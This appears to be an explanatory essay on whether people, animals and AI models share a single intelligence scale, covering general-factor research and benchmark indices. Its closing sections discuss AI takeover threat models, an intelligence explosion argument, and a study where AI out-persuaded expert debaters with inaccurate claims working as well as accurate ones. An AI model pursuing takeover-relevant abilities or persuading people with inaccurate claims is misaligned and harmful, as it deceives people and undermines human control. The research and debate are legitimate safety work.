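The monkeys' success with the shortcut is probably the strongest case. The students received course credit however they played, while the monkeys earned a banana-flavored pellet for each correct trial. But the students made so few mistakes that they were hardly careless. The monkeys did have more to gain from the shortcut, because they often made mistakes with the full sequence and never with the shortcut. That probably wasn't the main reason for the difference, though, because people took the shortcut less often in the original game, where the sequence was harder and they too had more to gain.

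The students may also have thought they were supposed to follow the sequence. In other studies with the original game, half the students kept following the sequence even after the experimenter told them not to be afraid to try something new, and about 30% did so after watching a video of the shortcut. So most people can use the shortcut once they have seen it. Monkeys are better at finding it without help, and no group of people tested so far has come close to them. People therefore don't dominate capuchins on any list of tasks that includes this game, even though people learned its rule about forty times faster.

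## Whether abilities rise and fall together

Monkeys are better at finding the shortcut and people at learning the rule, but a single score for each species would hide this. How much any single score hides depends on whether abilities rise and fall together. If agents that do well on one test also do well on the others, an average loses little information, and the choice of weights hardly matters. If strengths on some tests usually come with weaknesses on others, two agents with the same average may have very different abilities.

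### The general factor

Suppose a large group of adults takes four tests. The table gives an invented correlation for each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means scores on one test perfectly predict scores on the other, and 0 means they don't help with the prediction. A negative correlation means people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

| Invented correlations | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Remembering digits |
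|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Remembering digits | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who beat the average on one test tend to beat it on the others. Psychologists call this pattern a *positive manifold*. To summarize it, they can rescale the four tests to have the same spread, then find the weighted total that accounts for the most variation in the scores. This total is the *first component*, and here it accounts for about 63% of the variation. The other 37% comes from people's particular strengths and weaknesses, and from luck on the day. A *general factor*, or *g*, is a summary of this kind. It describes how strongly scores on different tests rise and fall together within one population.

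The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. With four tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 62.5%. With four unrelated tests, it is still 25%, because each test contributes a quarter of the variation.

One number can also leave out much of the variation when some of the correlations are strong. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic had a correlation of 0.6, as did puzzles and digits, but the two pairs were uncorrelated with each other. The first component would account for only 40% of the variation and a second for another 40%, so we would need two numbers to describe each person.

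*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the human evidence before applying the same methods to AI. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the positive manifold in 1904, and researchers have since found it in many sets of tests and many populations. The first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. Scores for *g* calculated from quite different sets of tests rank people almost identically, with correlations above 0.95. These scores also help predict how well people will do at school and at work, and how healthy they will be.

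Critics such as Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner object that a single factor hides distinct abilities. Robert Sternberg objects that the usual tests favor analytical reasoning over creative and practical skill. These criticisms are compatible with the correlations, because a factor that accounts for half of the variation leaves half unexplained, and researchers can only find correlations between abilities they test.

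### A summary or a cause?

*g* may only summarize people's test scores, as a stock market index summarizes share prices without pushing them up. It may instead reflect a real capacity, such as fast processing in the brain, that helps people with every test. The correlations between test scores alone don't show which is right.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed how a general factor could arise without any general capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test uses a random 60 of them with equal weight. Two tests will share about 36 abilities, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With four such tests, the first component accounts for 70% of the variation, more than researchers usually find in people, although no ability is useful for everything.

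According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities help one another to develop. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier and helps with word problems in arithmetic. After some years, children who are ahead in one ability will tend to be ahead in the others, even if the abilities were unrelated at first.

Which theory is right matters little for predicting how a person will do on another test, but much more for comparing different kinds of mind. If *g* were the speed of some process in the brain, we could try to measure the same process in a chimpanzee. But if *g* only summarizes how human abilities overlap, a mind with different abilities may have nothing corresponding to it.

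### General factors in animals

In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the animal research. They concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still need to check whether a statistical factor in animals reflects it. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too, and a general factor accounted for 38% of the variation, compared with the 20% expected if the tasks were unrelated.

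A 2020 meta-analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found weaker evidence across many species. It combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks, which averaged only about 0.19. With four tests, the first component would then explain about 39% of the variation, not far above the 25% for unrelated tests. The true correlations may be higher, because animal tests are often short and their results depend partly on luck, which makes abilities look less related than they are. If luck caused half of the variation in each score, a true correlation of 0.38 would be measured as 0.19. But even 0.38 is lower than most of the correlations in the table above.

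These studies compare individuals of the same species. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared species by giving the same problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some problems were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or using someone's gesture to find a reward. The children and the chimpanzees both solved about two thirds of the physical problems, and the orangutans solved somewhat fewer. On the social problems, the children were right about three quarters of the time and the apes about a third.

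One overall score would put the children ahead of the chimpanzees, but would not show that nearly all of their lead came from the social problems. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues examined which abilities rose and fell together in the same chimpanzees and children. Both species had a separate factor for spatial problems. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, while the children had one for physical problems and another for social ones. So abilities may not form the same groups in two closely related species.

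Juliane Bräuer and colleagues argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that there is not "one cognition", and that skills such as using tools, cooperating and following a pointing finger evolved independently, in whichever species needed them. Dogs' skill with human gestures and crows' skill with tools fit this view. Apes are much more closely related to us than dogs are, but they usually can't find hidden food by following a pointing finger unless they have had a lot of contact with people. Bräuer and colleagues say that researchers who expect these skills to occur together are treating the human mind as the standard for every other.

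They also point out that wild apes rarely show one another where food is, so a test with human gestures has little to do with an ape's life. This weakens the comparison between children and apes, because in the social tasks the children were dealing with a member of their own species and the apes were not. That may explain some of the children's lead, though probably not all of it. A fairer test would have to include social problems that apes face with other apes.

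Bräuer and colleagues could be right even if every species has a strong general factor. Some dogs might be better than other dogs at everything, while dogs as a species are good at reading human gestures and bad at using tools.

### Why a factor within a species can't rank species

The following table gives invented scores for three people and three birds on two memory tests.

| Invented scores out of 100 | Remembering places | Remembering a sequence of sounds |
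|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 90 |
| Bird 1 | 70 | 20 |
| Bird 2 | 80 | 30 |
| Bird 3 | 90 | 40 |

Within each species, the correlation between the two tests is 1, so a single number describes each individual's results perfectly. But neither species is ahead overall, because every bird beats every person at places and loses to every person at sounds. Across all six individuals, the correlation is about −0.8. The general factor within each species is as strong as possible, but it doesn't help to rank a person against a bird.

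Scores on a general factor also usually have no meaning outside the group that produced them. A score of zero is the average for the group tested, so a person and a mouse can both score zero without having the same ability.

Researchers looking for a factor that ranks species have to treat each species as one case. Simon Reader and colleagues did this in 2011 for 62 primate species. They counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and getting at hidden food, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species. Species with many reports of one behavior tended to have many of the others. This is better evidence for ranking primates than any factor found within a single species. But the ranking depends on what observers happened to notice and publish, and a correlation among primates is no reason to expect one among bats, crows and machines.

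### General factors in AI models

Krakauer applies the same method to language models, using their scores on benchmarks (standard AI tests) instead of people's scores on psychological tests. The full dataset covers 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Nineteen models have scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU (questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For these models, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

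Other researchers have found a somewhat weaker factor in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covers 96 versions of recent models, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate version. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

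| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 versions | 12 | 79.4% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |

All four figures are higher than the 40% to 60% typical for people. But they are not all independent, because Zhu took scores from the website Artificial Analysis, and so did Haznitrama and colleagues. The number of benchmarks has only a small effect on these percentages, since twelve unrelated benchmarks would give about 8% and five would give 20%.

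### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer's title refers to a rise and fall. Krakauer looks for changes over time by dividing the models into four periods and analyzing each separately, using every main benchmark except GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
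| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 most companies were using the same method, training bigger models on more text. Later they started to specialize, for example by training some models to write code or to reason at length before answering. A model trained to reason might then improve a lot at competition mathematics but hardly at all at recalling facts.

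This is plausible, but the fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence for it. The 64% comes from only four models, too few for Krakauer's statistical test. Krakauer ran the test on the seven models from the previous period, shuffling their scores many times to remove any real connection between the benchmarks. The first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a figure that high more often.

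With all five benchmarks, the first component falls from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. This comparison is more reliable because each period has seven models, though that is still very few. Some of the fall could come from the tests rather than the models. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% over these two periods, and many models got close to full marks on the easier benchmarks. When nearly every model scores between 90% and 95%, the differences between them are mostly noise, which lowers correlations.

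Krakauer also concludes that models trade one ability for another, such as knowledge for programming. After subtracting the general component from the scores, Krakauer finds that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the general component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The remainders must then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, the correlations would average −0.25 even without any trade-offs.

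After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and arithmetic word problems still correlate with writing short programs (0.53). These pairs suggest that a second dimension may exist, but Krakauer's statistical test doesn't confirm one in any sample large enough to test.

Zhu's data are from July 2026 and include newer and harder benchmarks on which models still differ a lot. One component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation there. We can't compare this directly with Krakauer's figures because the benchmarks are different, but the general factor doesn't seem to be disappearing.

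### Later models are better at everything

Among children aged four to twelve, those with bigger feet are better readers, because older children have bigger feet and have had more practice reading. If we compare only children of the same age, the correlation almost disappears.

Release dates could create a general factor among AI models in the same way. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, so in a sample with both, benchmark scores will be strongly correlated even if unrelated improvements raised each score. Krakauer checks this by estimating how much scores on each benchmark rise per year, then looking at whether each model does better or worse than expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations are still positive.

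Zhu makes a similar adjustment, but measures the general factor's share of only the variation that the benchmarks have in common. This share falls from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points. Zhu also warns that adjusting for dates removes real progress between earlier and later models.

Model size can have the same effect as release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 sets of reasoning problems from a public leaderboard and suspected that the general factor mostly reflected model size. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The strength of the factor also depends on how researchers model the scores. When Kearns assumed that scores rise with ability in a straight line, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared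 variation. With an S-shaped curve, which flattens near zero and full marks, two factors accounted for about 40% each.

Similar training is another possible cause. Companies train their models on much of the same text from the internet, so a model that has seen more of it may do better on many benchmarks without having any general ability to reason. Companies also know which benchmarks customers look at, and may try to improve their scores on all of them at once. Many models are also closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, and point out that many are modified versions of a few originals. The sample therefore provides much less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

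The general factor remains after all the adjustments for date and size, though it gets weaker. Someone who wants to summarize five years of progress can use the unadjusted factor, because it doesn't matter why the scores rose together. Someone choosing between two models from the same month needs the adjusted factor, which is a less complete summary. Someone who thinks the factor reveals a single mental capacity inside the models has to rule out the other explanations first. Size is probably one real common cause, because developers can make a model bigger and watch its scores rise on many benchmarks, whereas nobody can easily change *g* in people to see what happens. But a model's size is the number of adjustable values in it, which is not a mental capacity, just as the number of neurons in a brain is not.

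### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but most models had taken only some of the benchmarks. They therefore estimated an ability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark together, using the formula

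score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number α controls how quickly scores rise as ability increases. GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 33% and 88%. Two models' abilities can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models' results link those tests. The index is still a composite score, so it depends on the choice of benchmarks and on how finely they are divided.

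Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model. They assumed it could in order to try the simplest method first, and that method works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation on average. But it misses some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models do the reverse.

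Greg Burnham, also of Epoch, looked for such patterns in essentially the same data. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that two components account for most of the variation. The first is roughly the general ability that the index measures. He named the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it resemble Claude models, which are typically strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. Two models with the same index score can therefore be good at different tasks.

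Zhu measured how much a second or third number would help predict models' benchmark scores. Four of the study's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with software tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was larger than chance would explain, but it appeared only with the simpler prediction methods, which were also the most accurate. For these benchmarks, at least, using only the average loses a small amount of predictive information.

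Small losses can still matter a lot for deciding which model is best, even if a single score is a good guide to which models are strong. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on their leaderboard by the general factor, after adjusting for differences such as who had submitted each model. The order was broadly similar, and about 90% of the models in the original top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

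### Where people would go on the line

None of these results places people on the same scale as the models. Krakauer converts the general component to a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, and 100 is o1-preview, the strongest. GPT-4's score of 58 puts it a little more than halfway between those two models. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 has 58% of some maximum intelligence. The analysis includes no people, so it doesn't show whether a typical adult would score 20, 58 or 300.

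A person's score on one benchmark wouldn't be enough to place them on Epoch's scale. The scale's fixed point, with a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1, is WinoGrande, a common-sense test of working out which word a sentence refers to. If someone answered 94% of its questions correctly, the formula would give them an ability of about 2.75, just above GPT-5. But the same person might solve no problems from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, which would put them far below GPT-5. One number can stand for both abilities in models because the two have improved together, but most people have common sense about sentences and never learn advanced mathematics.

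Haznitrama and colleagues provide some direct evidence that people and models find different things hard. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the harder version with images when they had to remember their own moves, and they scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. Ten AI models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version. People mainly had difficulty remembering, while the models had trouble using information they could already see.

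Models did better when the same puzzle came as text instead of an image, but people did much better with images on a test of visual patterns. People got about 81% right with images in an earlier study, and about 44% right with text in a small trial. Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the tests that were hard for people were also hard for each model. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people on this about as closely as people match one another. The other eight models either showed no match or tended to do relatively well where people struggled.

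With so few people, these results are only a first indication, but they show that the comparison can depend on the test format. Using only text, the researchers would have found that the best models matched or beat the people, while using only difficult images would have made most models look far worse than people. A general factor among the models doesn't help us choose between the formats, because we can't infer from it how people would score on either.

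To put people and models on one scale, researchers would have to give the same tests to a large and varied sample of both, with the same access to notes, tools and time. They could then compare people and models with equal total scores. If both had about the same chance of getting each question right, the total would mean the same thing for both, and a higher total would be good evidence of more of the same ability. If the people usually passed the image questions and failed the algebra, while the models did the opposite, their equal totals would reflect different strengths. Researchers would also need to check that the correlations between tests were similar in both groups, and that the results held for tests they hadn't used to build the scale.

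If people and models failed these checks, researchers could still look for dominance one ability at a time, but without using the general factor.

Including animals would be harder, because the tests couldn't use language. A chimpanzee, a child and a language model could all attempt a version of only a few tasks, such as looking for a hidden reward without checking the same place twice. Researchers could build a scale from a dozen tasks like this and find out whether the same ones were hard for people, animals and machines. Even if they were, the scale would cover only abilities that animals can show without words, leaving out reading, mathematics and most of what else the AI benchmarks measure.

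## Whether forecasts about AI need a single scale of intelligence

Researchers may never be able to put people, animals and machines on one scale of intelligence. Kelly thinks this should make us less afraid of AI, because he believes people who predict that superhuman AI will take over the world assume such a scale exists.

### From "no single scale" to "no takeover"

Kelly traces the fear of an AI takeover to five assumptions: AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate, it will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours, silicon can support human intelligence, intelligence can grow without limit, and a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He finds no evidence for any of them and concludes that the fear is "more akin to a religious belief". The lack of a single scale matters most for the claims about exponential and limitless growth, since both require a scale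 along which intelligence can grow.

This doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely. As Princeton CITP points out, superintelligence could exist even if Kelly is right on all five points, because it "only needs to outperform us". A takeover might require even less, since an army can conquer a country whose people are better at farming, medicine and music if it is better at fighting.

Kelly accepts that the chance of an AI takeover is above zero and agrees that engineers should give AI systems values that match ours. But a meaningless claim can't have even a small chance of being true, so his estimate can't rest on the argument that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

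Kelly's best argument is probably the one against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new, and biologists have to wait for cells to grow. He expects that inventing new kinds of minds will take experiments and time too. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could take over within days of its invention, but it applies equally whether intelligence has one dimension or hundreds.

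### People and chimpanzees

People who fear an AI takeover often compare our future relationship with it to chimpanzees' relationship with us. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used this comparison in a reply to Chollet. We are somewhat like chimpanzees but smarter, and we control their future while they have no control over ours.

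Chimpanzees are stronger than people and climb better, and a reader commenting on the post says they also beat people at games that reward unpredictable choices. People still cut down their forests. One species can control another's fate without being better at every task, because some abilities, such as making weapons and organizing large groups, matter much more for power than others. If AI became far better than people at those abilities, we might not be safe even if we were still better at other tasks, such as working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

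The comparison is much weaker as evidence that the smarter side usually wins, because it is only one case. The post points out that chimpanzees also live alongside lions and leopards, which sometimes kill them. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but they don't control what happens to leopards. The post suggests that people crossed some threshold that other animals haven't. AI might cross another one, but it is hard to judge how likely that is from a single example.

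Intelligence can also be of little use in a conflict. Another reader gives the example of two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel beats a rational opponent, whose best response is to swerve, and locking a wheel doesn't take much intelligence.

Human control may also owe more to language, culture and population size than to individual brains. Our species is roughly 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000. David Chapman's *Better without AI* says that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. One objection is that early people already depended on techniques they had learned from one another, such as cooking, but those techniques are culture too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes isolated groups that lost the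 ability to make boats and other complex technology when their populations became too small, presumably without any change in their brains. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) similarly credits human achievement to "communities of knowledge", in which each person relies on what many others have found out and written down.

One comment probably exaggerates in claiming that a child who grew up without human culture would be no more intelligent than a chimpanzee. Psychologists have raised several chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to talk as children do, so something about human brains must help people use culture. In Herrmann's experiments, nearly all of the children's lead over chimpanzees came from social problems, such as copying a solution, so the important difference may be a talent for learning from others.

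If so, a machine that was only cleverer than any one person might have little power, like a genius alone in a forest. But AI systems already learn from more text than anyone could read, and developers can copy a trained system quickly, while a human expert takes decades to train. It is unclear how much these advantages matter. People pass on far more knowledge than chimpanzees, who pass on very little, but getting even better at passing on knowledge may matter less than being able to do it at all.

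### An explosion in a single ability

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seems to need a single scale, because each machine has to be more intelligent than the one that designed it. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument without one. He replaces intelligence with two abilities, *G* and *H*. *G* is an ability that helps its owner to build systems with more of the same ability, and programming might be an example. *H* is an ability that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. The argument needs three claims:

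- People can build a system with more *G* than they have.
- When *G* increases from one system to the next, the amount of *G* that the system can give its successor increases by at least the same proportion.
- A large enough increase in *G* will bring any given level of *H*.

Suppose people have a *G* of 100 and can build a system with 110. That system has 10% more *G* than people, so it can build one with at least 10% more than the one people built, or 121. The next has at least 133, and the 49th has more than 100 times the human level. *H* rises too, though not necessarily at the same rate. A war, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to build more successors could stop the process. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle.

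No step in this argument compares overall intelligence, so the machines could remain worse than people at many things. But the argument is interesting only if abilities that matter rise with *G*. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and warns that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

The argument does need a scale for *G* on which proportions are meaningful. Scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10% each time, but on a logarithmic scale they become 2, 2.04 and 2.08, and the second proportional gain is slightly smaller than the first. Chalmers admits that the argument almost certainly fails on some rescaled measures, and asks for a measure that fits our ordinary judgments. When Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too human-centered, Chalmers replied that such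 a measure would at least capture something we care about.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Proportional growth is the hardest part of the argument to defend. If *G* started at 100 and rose by 10% in the first generation, 5% in the next, then 2.5% and so on, it would level off at about 121.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down in a similar way. He thinks a claim of extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He objects only to the growth, so most of what he says also applies to Chalmers's version.

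Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Slow steps can also hold up a whole process. If a program has ten parts that take equally long and engineers make nine of them instant, the program runs only ten times faster. Building better hardware also takes mines, factories and a lot of energy, and physics limits how small its parts can get. Kelly similarly says that experiments take time.

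Chalmers's evidence for proportional growth is thin. He argues that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He also doubts that Turing's advantage was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything.

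Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess and Go, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. A chess player who leads by 400 rating points should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player who leads by 800 should score about a hundred. If a program's rating rises steadily, this ratio grows exponentially against a fixed opponent. Neither the rating nor the ratio is the true amount of chess ability, so Chalmers and Thorstad both need to specify which measure they are using when they rely on a growth rate.

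His points about scarce ideas and slow steps don't have this problem, but they are mainly arguments against growth by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A machine somewhat better than the best people at designing AI could have large effects without causing an explosion.

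### What different forecasts require

| Forecast | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI will beat people at a named task | A scoring rule and a human baseline |
| AI will gain power over people | Measures of the abilities that bring power |
| Some ability will explode, as Chalmers describes | A numerical scale for that ability, and evidence that it helps to build better successors |
| AI will surpass people in general | A list of tasks, and either the share that AI must win or a set of weights |
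| Intelligence will grow exponentially | A numerical scale for intelligence as a whole |

A machine might surpass people at programming or persuasion years before it surpassed them in general. A forecast of when AI will be able to replace people in almost every job has to address general ability, because a machine with a few great strengths could still be useless for most jobs. But the forecaster can do this without a single scale by counting the tasks at which the machine surpasses people instead of adding up scores.

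### Graphs with intelligence on the vertical axis

Forecasters sometimes draw AI progress as a curve of intelligence rising over time, with marks for a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, objects that AI is too unlike people to be put on the same scale. No person has the mix of strengths and weaknesses that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had. It could write computer code and text in dozens of languages, but when the writer asked it for exactly 269 words, it produced 401.

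One reader reported that OpenAI's o3 got the word count right on the same task, so other models didn't necessarily share this weakness. Another reader expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, in which case a single axis would work well enough. A defender of the post replied that the axis would be a poor description even then.

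If AI overtook people at nearly everything within a few years, a graph could reasonably show roughly when that happened. It still couldn't show that progress was speeding up, because that depends on the distances between the marks on its intelligence scale.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* illustrates this problem with a measure of brain size relative to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people by ratio (five times versus three times), but smaller by subtraction (2 points versus 5). Suppose AI takes ten years to get from the mouse score to the chimpanzee score. It would need another 25 years to reach the human score if it gains a fixed number of points each year, but only about seven if its score grows by a fixed percentage.

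Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances one level at a time, and that each new level takes exponentially more complexity. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion. But we can't tell whether each level adds the same amount of ability without knowing what a system can do at each one.

A graph avoids these problems if its vertical axis shows something measurable, such as a test score or the cost of a task. A benchmark index also gives the axis a definite meaning, but it includes people only if someone tests them too.

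### Persuasion, a narrow ability with wide effects

Persuasion is one ability that could have wide effects, because elections, fundraising and many policy decisions depend on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or with an AI about something unrelated. Participants weren't told whether their persuader was an AI or a human. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition,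 four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The table shows how many points each group of persuaders moved people toward the proposal, compared with the unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
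| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters spent eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages afterward, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

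AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote messages averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's messages similarly short and slow, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups that made more factual claims per conversation persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

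Whether AI is superhuman at persuasion therefore depends on whether speed counts. Comparing people with the slowed-down AI shows who argues better per word, but someone worried about an election should look at the normal version, because a campaign has no reason to slow its AI down.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

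The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers typing to strangers, and they might be harder to persuade in ordinary life.

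Even so, a campaign that contacts voters shortly before they vote may not need the effect to last. It could use a persuasive model even if the model could not count its own words, and nobody would have to decide whether the model was more intelligent than a debater.

### Measuring the abilities that matter

To test Chalmers's argument, researchers could give successive AI systems the same computing budget and time to design a successor, and then set each successor the same job. They would need to choose a measure of performance in advance and record how much human help each system had. Repeated gains of 10% would support Chalmers, while gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5% would support Thorstad. Researchers should also test each system at something else, such as planning scientific experiments, to find out whether systems that are better at designing AI are also better at that.

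A takeover would depend on more abilities, perhaps including long-term planning, persuading people, breaking into computers and getting money. Since people seem to owe much of their power to groups and shared knowledge, researchers should test teams of AI systems that can pass on what they learn, as well as single systems. They should also test how well people with their own AI tools can notice and stop such a team. If the AI team usually won, a takeover would be possible, and forecasters would then have to estimate how likely AI systems are to attempt one.
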